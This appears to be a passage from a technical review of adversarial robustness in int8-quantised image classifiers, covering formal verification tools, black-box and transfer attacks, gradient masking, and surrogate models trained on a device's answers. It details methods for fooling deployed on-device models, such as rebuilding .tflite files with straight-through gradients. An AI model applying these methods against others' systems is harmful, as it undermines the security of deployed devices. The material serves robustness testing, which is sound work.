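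This gives the model some support, but no reason to expect a benefit from int8. The formula predicts that the distance halves with each extra bit, but the measured results barely changed beyond 10 bits. Training evidently doesn't use the extra precision to make the regions ever smaller, so removing it may not move the boundaries back. The experiments also left activations unrounded and used only a one-step attack. The best results came from 1-bit weights with ReLU, and Gorsline and colleagues say that gradient masking, in which an attack fails for lack of a useful gradient, may explain them.

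### More bits can help or hurt

Both arguments predict a trend as the number of bits changes, but there may be no trend for a particular input. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) gives the example of rounding 5/16 (0.3125) to one, two or three binary digits after the point.

| Fractional bits | Grid step | 5/16 becomes |
|---|---|---|
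| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Suppose a classifier chooses class A whenever this value is above 0.3. It is right when the value is rounded to one bit, wrong with two bits and right again with three. Robustness can change in the same way. Giacobbe and colleagues build a small network that an attacker can fool at the middle of three precisions but not at the lower or higher one. They also show the reverse, where the network is robust only at the middle precision. A proof that the real-valued network, or a version with more bits, is robust therefore doesn't guarantee that the int8 version is.

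To see how often this matters, they trained a network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits and quantised it to between 6 and 10 bits. They checked whether any perturbation of one or two pixel levels could fool each version. For the 244 images on which every check finished, the table gives counts calculated from the percentages they reported.

| | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits | Real-valued |
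|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without an attack | 179 | 224 | 225 | 230 | 233 | 231 |
| Correct and robust | 170 | 211 | 217 | 223 | 223 | 223 |
| Correct but open to attack | 9 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

The last row shows no steady trend. The images in it also changed, and some were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10.

The real-valued network was provably robust on 223 images. The proof failed for seven of these in the 8-bit version and for 61 in the 6-bit version. Most of these failures are probably ordinary misclassifications, because an image evidently counts as not robust if the network misclassifies it without any attack. The number of correct classifications fell by six at 8 bits and by 52 at 6 bits. However, the proof failed for one image at 10 bits, where overall accuracy was slightly higher than before quantisation.

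### Proofs about the integer network

A gradient attack on the 7-bit network missed about 10% of the vulnerable images. To prove whether an image was vulnerable, Giacobbe and colleagues used an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. They wrote every multiplication, addition, shift and clamp in the network as operations on bits. The solver then searched for an input within the budget that would change the label. Any such input is an adversarial example. If the solver shows that none exists, the network is robust for that image and budget.

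The same method can prove other properties. For a network that predicts students' maths scores, Giacobbe and colleagues calculated the largest possible gap between the predicted scores of two students who differed only in gender. The gap was 15 points at 10 bits, 16 at 8 bits and 22 at 6 bits, although the average error on test data was about the same at all three.

Such proofs took a median of 18 minutes per image at 6 bits, 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits. A convolutional network with 2,238 neurons was manageable only at 6 bits. At 7 bits and above, the solver exceeded its 16-hour limit on every image.

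In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020), Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić reduced the time by first estimating each neuron's range. If a neuron's value can't reach the upper end of its grid, for example, the solver can skip the clipping case there. They tested a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters on handwritten digits. The median time fell from 2,798 seconds with the earlier encoding to 5 seconds, excluding images on which the solver timed out. The solver reached an answer for every image at a budget of one pixel level, but for only 74% at three levels and 56% at four. On pictures of clothing, it finished 41% at four levels. The usual budget is eight levels, twice the largest they tried.

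Henzinger and colleagues also prove that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, whereas verifying real-valued ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in NP. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and researchers generally believe that some of them are harder than any in NP.

The theorem has little relevance to int8, however. Its proof uses numbers with exponentially many bits and allows more complicated conditions on the output than "the label stays the same". With a fixed width of eight bits, anyone can check a proposed adversarial example by running the network once, so the robustness question stays in NP. The theorem doesn't explain the long running times, though they do show that such problems are hard for current solvers.

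### Integer intervals

A faster approach calculates the range of every neuron and stops there. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, describe each range by its centre μ and its radius r. A layer with weights w and biases b changes them as follows:

μᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ μⱼ + bᵢ

rᵢ = Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ| rⱼ

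The program then rescales, rounds and clamps both ends of the range. None of these operations can reverse the order of two numbers, so the true value stays between the new ends.

For the neuron with the budget of 8/255, the centre is the accumulator value of 9,658 and the radius is 8 × (79 + 127) = 1,648. The accumulator must therefore lie between 8,010 and 11,306, and the stored output between 34 and 47 steps. These are the outputs in the last two rows of the first table, so the range is exact for a single neuron. At the end of the network, the program checks whether the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class. If it is, no attack within the budget can change the label.

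With more layers, the ranges become too wide. Suppose two neurons always have the same output, somewhere between 34 and 47, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two as independent and gives a range from −13 to 13. These errors accumulate, so the final ranges may overlap even though the network is robust.

If that happens, a program can split the range of inputs into smaller parts and check each one. For a quantised network, the splitting must end because the number of integer inputs is finite. Lechner and colleagues prove that their procedure, which runs entirely on a graphics processor, always returns either a proof or a counterexample. But with 784 pixels and 17 possible values for each, there are about 10⁹⁶⁴ inputs within a budget of eight, so a difficult image may still take far too long.

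### What recent tools can handle

The early solvers modelled formats simpler than LiteRT's, with no zero-points and only powers of two as scales. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, present a tool called EQV that handles zero-points and arbitrary scales. It describes the network with linear inequalities over integers. To round a real value a to an integer y, for instance, it requires

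y − a ≤ 0.5 and a − y < 0.5

For the neuron's output of 40.56, the only integer that satisfies both is 41. EQV can also use gradients to search for an adversarial example or intervals to look for a proof, and it needs the slow integer solver only if both fail. This made it up to 100 times as fast as the solver alone, and it handled networks more than twice as large as earlier tools could.

Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) calculate how far a quantised network's outputs can be from the original's in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*. They use zonotopes, shapes that record which uncertainties neurons share and so avoid some of the imprecision of plain intervals. With such a bound, a robustness proof for the real-valued network could also apply to the quantised one. If no output can differ by more than e, and the correct class always leads by more than 2e in the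 original, the quantised network must give the same label.

The tests covered ten aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The simplest version of the method took 2 milliseconds on average, and a more precise one took 0.38 seconds. The precise version's bounds on the difference had an average width of 1.4 for a perturbation budget of 3/256, but 706 for a budget of 26/256. At 19/256, the bounds were almost identical for all three bit widths, so they mostly reflected the method's own approximations rather than the effect of rounding. The method is therefore most useful for small budgets.

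These networks are small even for microcontrollers. The digit classifier Henzinger and colleagues verified has more parameters than MLPerf Tiny's keyword-spotting model, but only 106 neurons after the input. MLPerf Tiny's image classifier produces 16,384 activations in its first layer alone, and each adds a rounding and clamping step to the verification problem.

A proof also covers only the arithmetic that the tool models, and chips differ in how they round. For the proof to cover a particular chip, the developer would have to give the tool that chip's rounding rule or widen every range to allow for the difference.

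## Attacking the integer model directly

Robustness can't yet be proved for a network as large as MLPerf Tiny's image classifier, so most tests of int8 robustness are attacks. The obvious approach is to attack the .tflite file itself. The file doesn't provide gradients, so FGSM and PGD can't be used on it, but several other attacks need only the model's scores or labels.

Such tests can make an int8 model look very robust when the rounding has only disabled the attack. A different attack may fool the same model while keeping its changes to the input within the same size limit.

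### Four attacks that use only outputs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate the gradient from the model's scores. To find out how pixel value i affects the loss f, their attack adds a small amount h to that value, subtracts the same amount from the original value, and compares the two results:

gradientᵢ ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

The vector eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001 for pixel values from 0 to 1. A full gradient takes 6,144 queries for the 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image, so ZOO saves time by updating only 128 values in each iteration.

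*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. The L∞ version first adds vertical stripes to the image, shifting each colour channel up or down by the full budget ε. It then repeatedly picks a square at random and shifts each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε, keeping the change only if it reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The squares get smaller as the attack goes on, and it stops as soon as the label changes.

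Boundary Attack and GeoDA need only the model's predicted label. Boundary Attack starts from a random image that the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original image in small random steps, keeping it misclassified. GeoDA uses binary search to find a point on the decision boundary and treats the boundary around that point as flat. It then estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary and moves the original image that way until the label changes.

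### How rounding hides the gradient

Gradient masking occurs when an attack can't find a useful gradient even though adversarial examples exist near the input. In an int8 model, rounding the input and rounding the scores can each cause this.

A camera's pixel values are multiples of 1/255, and an int8 model's input grid usually has the same step. ZOO estimates the gradient by shifting a pixel up and down by 0.0001, but half a step is about 0.00196, nearly 20 times as large. Both shifted values therefore round back to the original, so the model receives the same image twice and the estimated gradient is exactly zero.

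If a pixel value is next to a rounding threshold, rounding turns the 0.0002 difference between the probes into 1/255, and the estimated gradient is about 20 times too large.

A larger probe is of limited help because the scores are coarse too, with steps of 1/256, or about 0.0039. Suppose an attacker could lower the correct class's score by 0.5 by moving all 3,072 pixel values one step, each in its worst direction. Each value would contribute about 0.00016 on average. Probing one value a full step up and a full step down would change the score by about 0.0003, a twelfth of a score step. Most probes would show no change, and the rest would show a change about twelve times too large.

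ZOO also takes the logarithm of each class probability, so that it can measure small changes when one class dominates. But int8 quantisation rounds the smallest probabilities to 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Adding a tiny constant avoids the infinity but can't restore the differences that rounding removed.

Andriushchenko and colleagues say that gradient masking affects attacks that estimate gradients, as ZOO does, but not Square. Coarse scores can still stall Square. If a change to the image lowers the correct class's probability from 0.99999 to 0.999, Square would keep the change when given float32 scores. In int8, both probabilities become 255/256, so Square finds no improvement and discards the change. It can progress only by finding a square that lowers the int8 score by at least one step.

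Boundary Attack and GeoDA don't use scores, so this can't stall them. They can still lose moves smaller than half an input step.

### Masked gradients in binarised networks

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa encountered the same problem in much coarser networks, where every hidden weight and activation is either +1 or −1 (*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, 2017). The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. The adversarial examples in the last column come from a small substitute network that imitates the target.

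| Network, 256 filters in the first layer | FGSM on the network itself | FGSM examples from a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 78% | 39% |
| Binary with a learned scaling factor | 16% | 54% |

Binary networks appear far more robust under direct attack, but less robust against the substitute's examples. The scaling factor, which shrinks the activations in the hidden layers, removed the binary network's whole advantage under direct attack. Without it, the inputs to softmax in one of the networks were about four times as large, which pushes the probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient almost vanishes. Galloway and colleagues themselves suspected this kind of gradient masking, along with a second kind caused by the jagged gradients of binary units.

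They also tried drawing one layer's weights at random each time the network ran. After 100 iterations of C&W, a slow attack that looks for the smallest L2 change, these networks were still 46% to 71% accurate, compared with 1.8% for the best full-precision network. But the random weights changed at every step of the attack, so the gradient it followed kept changing too.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common such results were. They examined nine defences presented at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the six, which turned pixel values into a discrete code, fell to 0% accuracy.

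For operations such as rounding, they generalised the straight-through estimator by allowing any smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The attack worked far less well or not at all when they also used the approximation in the forward calculation. For defences that involve randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Galloway and colleagues' 71% could count as robustness only if their random weights also withstood that attack. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) develops attacks specifically for binary networks.

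### Ten attacks on three small models

Costa and Pinto's results show the same contradiction between direct and transferred attacks, even though int8 networks are quantised much more finely than binary ones. They trained three image classifiers, then quantised them following TFLite Micro's rules. The two DS-CNNs consist mainly of depthwise convolutions.

| Model | Task | float32 | int16 | int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
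| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10, ten classes | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| DS-CNN | Visual Wake Words, person or no person | 91.3% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| DS-CNN | Coffee plants, four classes | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

Six of the ten attacks need gradients: PGD, C&W, DeepFool, EAD, JSMA and AutoAttack. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, EAD is a variant of C&W that also limits the sum of all changes, and JSMA alters the most influential pixels one at a time. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including two improved versions of PGD. Costa and Pinto ran these six only on the float32 networks because they considered it impossible to compute an exact gradient for TFLite Micro's integer format. An exact gradient may not be necessary, though, since Athalye and colleagues broke most of their targets with approximate ones.

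Costa and Pinto ran the other four attacks (ZOO, Square, Boundary Attack and GeoDA) on all versions of each model. They aimed to make every attack strong enough to push the float32 network's accuracy below random guessing, then used the same settings on the integer versions. Some attacks never reached that strength, such as ZOO, which left the float32 coffee model at 92% accuracy. Settings tuned on float32 may also be too weak for an int8 model simply because the search is harder.

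The table shows the ResNet-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under direct attack. The last column shows the int8 model's accuracy on the examples the same attack produced for the float32 network.

| Attack | float32 | int16 | int8 | int8, with float32's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square, L2 | 47.3% | 46.6% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Square, L∞ | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
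| Boundary Attack | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 11.0% | 22.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |

ZOO left the int8 model's accuracy at 87.5%, the same as without an attack. The average distortion was zero in every norm, so ZOO had not changed any pixel values. This would happen if rounding erased ZOO's probes, although Costa and Pinto don't list the probe size they used. The attack was also weak because they ran it for only ten iterations, which at 128 values each would reach at most 1,280 of the image's 3,072 values.

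With a budget of 0.015, or about 4/255, the L∞ version of Square left the int8 model at 82.3% accuracy, but the float32 network's examples cut it to 29.9%. Anyone attacking the int8 model could have submitted those same images, so its true adversarial accuracy at this budget is at most 29.9%. The float32 examples were also more effective on the other two models. Attacking the int8 model directly left the person detector at 86.0% and the coffee model at 78.7%, while the float32 examples cut them to 67.7% and 59.9%. On CIFAR-10, Square worked almost as well on int16 as on float32. An int16 score can have much finer steps than an int8 score, so this is consistent with coarse scores having stalled the attack on int8.

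Boundary Attack and GeoDA fooled the int8 ResNet-8 using only its predicted labels, but needed larger changes to the input than on the float32 model. The average L2 distortion rose from 0.19 to 1.38 for Boundary Attack and from 0.77 to 2.08 for GeoDA. Both attacks failed against the person detector even in float32, so those results don't show how quantisation affects robustness.

Costa and Pinto recognise that gradient masking affected ZOO and Square. They used ZOO's method to estimate gradients for the CIFAR-10 models and found that 70.2% of the values were zero for float32, 72.7% for int16 and 88.2% for int8. The float32 figure is surprisingly high, because a float32 network's true gradient is rarely exactly zero for so many pixels. When the network is very confident, a tiny change to a pixel may alter the score by less than float32 can represent. The method therefore probably misses gradients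 in all three versions, and int8 makes the problem worse.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary

Costa and Pinto ran the gradient attacks on the float32 network and then transferred the examples, with very mixed success. The table shows the accuracy on each attack's CIFAR-10 examples. The last column is the reported total change divided by the number of pixel values, in steps of 1/255.

| Attack on the float32 network | float32 | int16 | int8 | Average change per value |
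|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% | 0.27 steps |
| C&W, L2 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% | 0.24 steps |
| EAD | 0.0% | 36.7% | 68.7% | 0.16 steps |
| JSMA | 0.0% | 22.4% | 34.0% | 0.47 steps |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% | 0.78 steps |
| C&W, L∞ | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% | 1.11 steps |

DeepFool stops just past the boundary. Costa and Pinto set it to overshoot by 0.8%, and its average L2 distortion was 0.08. Suppose the float32 boundary is 0.0800 away in the direction of the attack, so DeepFool stops at 0.0806. The example fails if quantisation moves the boundary out to 0.082, but still works if the boundary moves in to 0.078. When shifts in both directions are equally common, about half of the examples fail, even though the average distance to the boundary is unchanged.

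This is close to what happened with the int16 models. DeepFool's examples reduced the ResNet-8's accuracy to 46.1%, roughly half its normal level, and the person detector's to 49.9%.

On int8, rounding the input probably also removed many of DeepFool's perturbations. DeepFool moved the average pixel value by about a quarter of a step, and rounding undoes any change smaller than half a step. AutoAttack had a budget of 0.004, just over one step, so more of its perturbation survived. Its PGD-based attacks also keep increasing the loss within the budget, so their examples can end up well past the decision boundary. AutoAttack's examples reduced the int8 person detector's accuracy to 2.2% and the coffee model's to 9.5%, compared with 69.9% and 40.6% for DeepFool's.

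JSMA is an exception to the pattern in the last column because it makes large changes to a few values. Its average change was below half a step, but those few changes were too large for rounding to remove.

On a device with an 8-bit camera, rounding the input gives int8 no real advantage, because a float32 network would receive rounded pixel values too. Costa and Pinto rounded the examples only for the integer models. A fairer test would give the same rounded images to all three versions.

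Input rounding could also explain why the int8 model's accuracy under transferred PGD examples fell in sudden drops on CIFAR-10 and the coffee images, while the accuracy of the float32 and int16 models declined smoothly. If PGD moves a pixel value by its full budget, rounding removes the change until the budget reaches half a step, then turns it into a full step. But the listed PGD budgets, from 0.0002 to 0.0008, are all below half a step, so they don't fit a fall in int8 accuracy and may be a misprint.

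A tester can make adversarial examples transfer better by requiring the wrong class to lead by a margin, which the C&W attack sets with the parameter κ. According to Chen and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for direct attacks but recommended a large value for transfer. Costa and Pinto don't list the value they used.

They also state that transferred examples affect int16 models more than int8 ones. This is true of most of the gradient attacks, but not of all the others. Square's L∞ examples reduced ResNet-8's accuracy to 37.4% in int16 and 29.9% in int8, and Boundary Attack's examples reduced the coffee model's accuracy to 55.1% in int16 and 43.8% in int8.

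### Does int8 move images away from the boundary?

Costa and Pinto conclude that the average image lies farther from the decision boundary in an int8 network, as Gorsline and colleagues' geometric model predicts. Their evidence is that Boundary Attack and GeoDA needed larger distortions and that DeepFool's examples transferred poorly.

The DeepFool results can't support the conclusion, because DeepFool measured distances only in the float32 network. Its examples fail on int8 if the boundary has moved, whether or not the average distance to the boundary has grown. On CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack needed an average L2 distortion of 0.21 when it attacked the int16 model directly, hardly more than the 0.19 it needed for float32. Yet the int16 model still had 63.1% accuracy on the float32 examples. The boundaries differed enough to make most of the examples fail, although the attack found them at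 nearly the same average distance.

The larger distortions on int8 are better evidence, but an attack can only give an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. AutoAttack's changes to the images had an average L2 length of 0.17 and reduced the int8 ResNet-8's accuracy to 9.8%. Even if rounding turned every change into a full int8 step, the length would be only 0.22. Most images therefore have an int8 adversarial example within about 0.22. Boundary Attack stopped at an average of 1.38, more than six times as far.

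The coffee model shows a similar gap. Boundary Attack needed an average distortion of 25.56 on int8, but AutoAttack's examples reduced accuracy to 9.5% with an average distortion of 2.87. Boundary Attack also overestimates distances in float32 networks. On the float32 coffee model, it needed 7.15, while DeepFool needed 0.80. The rise in Boundary Attack's distortion from float32 to int8 may therefore mostly reflect a harder search. The true distance may still have increased slightly. To measure the increase, a tester could run a strong attack at several budgets and record the smallest one that fools the int8 model on each image.

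Costa and Pinto also attribute poor transfer to the original and integer models having gradients that point in different directions. They converted the integer models back to float32 and compared their gradients with the original's by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The similarity was 0.99 for the coffee model but 0.00 for the other two, even at int16.

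A cosine of 0.00 is hard to reconcile with the AutoAttack results. If the gradients were at right angles, a small change that raised the float32 network's loss would barely affect the int8 network's loss, and AutoAttack's examples should work little better than random noise. But they left the int8 ResNet-8 at 9.8% and the person detector at 2.2%. A model converted back to float32 should also differ from the original only by small rounding errors in its weights. A fault in the conversion or the comparison seems more likely than a complete loss of alignment.

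### Signs of a misleading test

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed because of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM works better than an iterative one such as PGD.
- An attack with less information about the model works better than one with more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
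- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The second sign is easy to check on a .tflite model by running the float32 network's adversarial examples through it, which takes one inference per image. If they fool the int8 model more often than the direct attack does, as happened with ZOO and Square, the direct attack was too weak. The third sign, accuracy that remains when there is no limit on the change, always means the attack has failed, because an attacker could then replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a lorry.

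The tester can also log the scores the model returns during the attack. If nearly all pairs of probes give identical scores, the attack had almost no score differences to guide its search. An average distortion of zero, as in the ZOO experiment, is an even clearer warning sign.

A test that shows none of these signs may still be misleading. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise to the network. They argue that the five signs don't cover every case, and criticise researchers for treating the list as sufficient proof that a defence doesn't rely on masking. It is therefore safer to combine attacks that work in different ways, and to count an image as robust only if none of them, direct or transferred, fools the int8 model within the budget.

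## Attacking the integer model with gradients from another model

An attacker who can't get useful gradients from an int8 model can compute them on a similar model, use them to make adversarial images, and try those images on the int8 model. The similar model may be the float32 original, a copy of the int8 model with simulated rounding, or a surrogate trained on the device's outputs. The gradients only have to be accurate enough to find images that fool the int8 model.

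### The claim that white-box attacks are impossible

Costa and Pinto give two reasons for not running white-box attacks on their integer models. They say that an exact gradient is impossible because the split between integer and fractional bits differs from array to array, and that the straight-through estimator doesn't apply to models in TFLite Micro's format.

Neither reason rules out a gradient attack. The scale of each array is a constant stored in the file, and multiplying by a constant is easy to differentiate. Rounding is the main obstacle, but quantisation-aware training for the same int8 format already handles it with the straight-through estimator.

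For the neuron with inputs 0.60 and 0.20, the stored output is 41 steps. Raising the first input by 0.0001 leaves the output at 41, so the exact gradient is zero. If the estimator ignores the rounding, it gives the two stored weights, 0.4976 and −0.80, as the gradient. PGD can use this gradient to find the change of 8/255 per input that raises the stored output from 41 to 47.

Costa and Pinto consider converting the integer model back to float32 and attacking that, but object that this would only measure transfer. The distinction matters little to a tester, because an image that stays within the budget and fools the int8 model is an adversarial example for that model, wherever the gradient came from.

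### Transfer from the float32 original

A developer usually still has the float32 network, so using its gradients to attack the integer model is the easiest test to run. The tester attacks the float32 network with PGD, rounds the altered images to whole pixel levels, checks that they are still within the perturbation budget, and runs them through the .tflite file. The attack should use the whole budget, because examples that stop just past the float32 network's decision boundary often fail to fool the integer model.

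Eslami Abyane and Hemmati, in *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms* (2021), took such failures as evidence that quantisation protects a model. They compared TensorFlow Lite with PyTorch Mobile on an HTC phone, using three ImageNet classifiers and 3,000 images that all the PC versions had classified correctly. They made the adversarial images on a PC by attacking the float32 models, saved them as PNG files and tested the phone models on them.

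Neither framework was consistently more robust. The attacks succeeded less often on the quantised models in every case. The median drop in success rate was 3.55 percentage points for FGSM, 2.43 for BIM (which repeats FGSM in small steps) and 23.77 for Boundary Attack. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati conclude that quantisation is a simple defence that needs few resources.

But they never attacked a quantised model directly, so their figures show only how many adversarial examples made on float32 models still worked on the quantised ones. Boundary Attack's examples end up very close to the decision boundary, and saving them as PNG files stopped many from fooling even the float32 models. FGSM and BIM aim for a high loss within the perturbation budget, here 0.005 (about 1.3/255), and their examples lost little of their effect. FGSM had fooled the float32 MobileNetV2 in TensorFlow Lite on 77% of the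 images, so a drop of three or four points is small.

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) found much poorer transfer in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*. They trained float32 networks and networks of one to four bits on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, then tried each network's adversarial examples on the others. FGSM and BIM examples often failed on a network with a different number of bits. C&W examples transferred better if the attack required the wrong class to lead by a margin, but this made the changes to the images larger.

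Bernhard and colleagues offer two explanations: rounding cancels some perturbations, and the networks' gradients pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities fairly close to 0.

These results are a poor guide to int8 conversion. Each low-bit network was trained separately, so its weights could differ from the float32 network's by much more than a rounding error. Post-training int8 conversion changes the weights much less, and AutoAttack's examples transferred well to Costa and Pinto's int8 models.

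Another network's gradient can also help an attacker when its cosine with the target network's gradient is close to 0. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions is typically about 0.02. If two networks' gradients have a cosine of 0.1, following the first network's gradient raises the second network's loss a tenth as fast as following the second network's own gradient, but about five times as fast as random noise typically does.

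The number of bits in the input also affects transfer. *TREND* (2020) reports very low transfer to CIFAR-10 networks whose input images had only one or two bits per value. An int8 model keeps eight bits, which is all that most cameras supply, so it doesn't get this benefit.

### A copy with simulated rounding

A tester can also rebuild the int8 model in a framework that computes gradients. The tester uses the scales and zero-points in the .tflite file to convert each integer weight back to a real number and to add fake quantisation wherever the device would store an activation as int8. The copy then rounds its activations much as the device does, and the straight-through estimator provides a gradient for the rounding.

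Small mistakes in the copy can weaken the attack, so the copy's outputs should first be compared with the .tflite model's on ordinary images. The final adversarial images should be tested on the .tflite model, or preferably on the board, because the copy may round a few values differently.

The direct attacks by Bernhard and colleagues show how much this kind of gradient can help. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks with quantised weights and activations. Like ZOO, SPSA estimates a gradient from the model's outputs, but changes all the pixel values at once in random directions.

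| Attack | float32 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 79% | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| ZOO | 0% | 56% | 83% | 76% | 73% |
| SPSA | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C&W with the straight-through estimator | 3% | 11% | 6% | 9% | 5% |

The two attacks other than ZOO fooled the quantised networks on most images, although the networks look very robust when tested with ZOO alone. When Bernhard and colleagues quantised only the weights, ZOO reduced accuracy to 0% at every bit width. Rounding the activations had therefore blocked ZOO.

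*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) is more favourable to quantisation. It reports that even successful attacks on quantised networks needed larger changes to the image, which would make the changes easier to detect. However, as with Costa and Pinto's results for Boundary Attack, this may only mean that smaller changes were harder to find. In Bernhard and colleagues' tests, C&W needed an average L2 change of 0.58 for the float32 network and between 0.55 and 0.60 for the networks with two to four bits. It needed a clearly larger change only for the 1-bit network, at 0.78.

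REOM, the conversion tool from *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, automates the rebuilding of model files extracted from apps. It converts them to ONNX, an exchange format for neural networks, and then to PyTorch. Existing converters worked on only 16 of the 244 models that Zhou and colleagues tried, often because they couldn't handle the quantisation operations. REOM failed on 18, all of which had custom or outdated operations.

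REOM replaces the integer weights with real numbers. To quantise an activation, it divides by the scale, adds the zero-point and clips the result, but does not round it, which makes the gradient easy to compute. In most cases, the output differed from that of the .tflite model by less than 0.1% of the output range on average, and accuracy on nine classifiers changed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

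Rounding errors are small at eight bits, so leaving them out may not matter much. Still, attacking through a copy that simulates every rounding step would be a stricter test. Bernhard and colleagues ran such attacks only on networks with four bits or fewer.

### Gradients that vanish at the output

Even with the straight-through estimator, a gradient can disappear at the output layer. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, studied this in networks with binary weights. On CIFAR-10, PGD with a budget of 8/255 left a VGG-16 with binary weights and activations at 78.0% accuracy. Restarting the attack 20 times from different random points lowered accuracy only to 59.3%.

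The cause becomes clear if the gradient is split into two factors:

∂L/∂x = (p − y) · J

Here p is the list of class probabilities, y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and J describes how each logit, or input to softmax, changes with each pixel value. If the network is so confident that p equals y, the gradient is zero whatever J is.

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a logit 20 higher than the other class's. The correct class then has a probability of about 0.999999998, which float32 rounds to exactly 1. This makes the first factor zero, so the gradient gives PGD no direction to step in.

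Gupta and Ajanthan multiply the logits by a positive number β before softmax, but only while computing the gradient. With β = 0.1, the lead of 20 becomes 2, the probability of the correct class falls to 0.88, and the first factor has a magnitude of about 0.12. Because β is positive, the scaling doesn't change the order of the logits, so the predicted label stays the same.

β can be set in two ways. The first is to use the inverse of the average singular value of J, which measures how strongly the network enlarges small changes, and to reduce β if the correct class's probability is still within 0.01 of 1. The second is to search for the β at which the gradient responds most strongly to small changes in the image. With either method, the attack reduced the VGG-16's accuracy from 78.0% to 0.02% or less.

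A fixed β can make an attack weaker. On a float32 network that Gupta and Ajanthan had trained on adversarial examples, accuracy was 48.7% under ordinary PGD and 61.3% under PGD with β = 0.1. Choosing β from J reduced accuracy to 47.2%.

Int8 models may need this correction less often than binary ones, because an int8 model's logits are usually close to those of its float32 original. Gupta and Ajanthan's method made little difference to the float32 networks, which PGD already fooled almost every time. They also found no masking in binary networks for ImageNet that kept the first and last layers in floating point. But checking for zero gradients is easy, and a tester can avoid one source of them by reading the logits instead of the int8 softmax scores.

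### A surrogate trained on the device's answers

An outsider may have neither the float32 network nor the .tflite file. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, assume that the attacker can handle the device for a while, send it images through its camera connection, and read the predicted label from an output pin. The attacker knows that the model uses int8 but has no access to its scores, weights or architecture.

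Huckelberry and colleagues first used Copycat CNN, which sends unlabelled images to the device, records its outputs and trains a surrogate model on them. They then ran FGSM or PGD on the surrogate and tested the resulting adversarial images on the device's model. The targets were MLPerf Tiny's image classifier and its person detector, which uses the Visual Wake Words dataset. For each target, they made 50,000 queries and trained a ResNet-50 or a MobileNet for ten epochs, starting from public ImageNet weights.

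They then attacked 1,000 test images with a budget of 8/255, and did the same with float32 versions of both targets.

| Task | Attack on the surrogate | int8 before | int8 after | float32 before | float32 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 85.3% | 38.0% | 84.8% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 85.3% | 50.0% | 84.8% | 51.1% |
| Visual Wake Words | PGD | 86.1% | 75.7% | 86.5% | 74.4% |
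| Visual Wake Words | FGSM | 86.1% | 73.4% | 86.5% | 75.5% |

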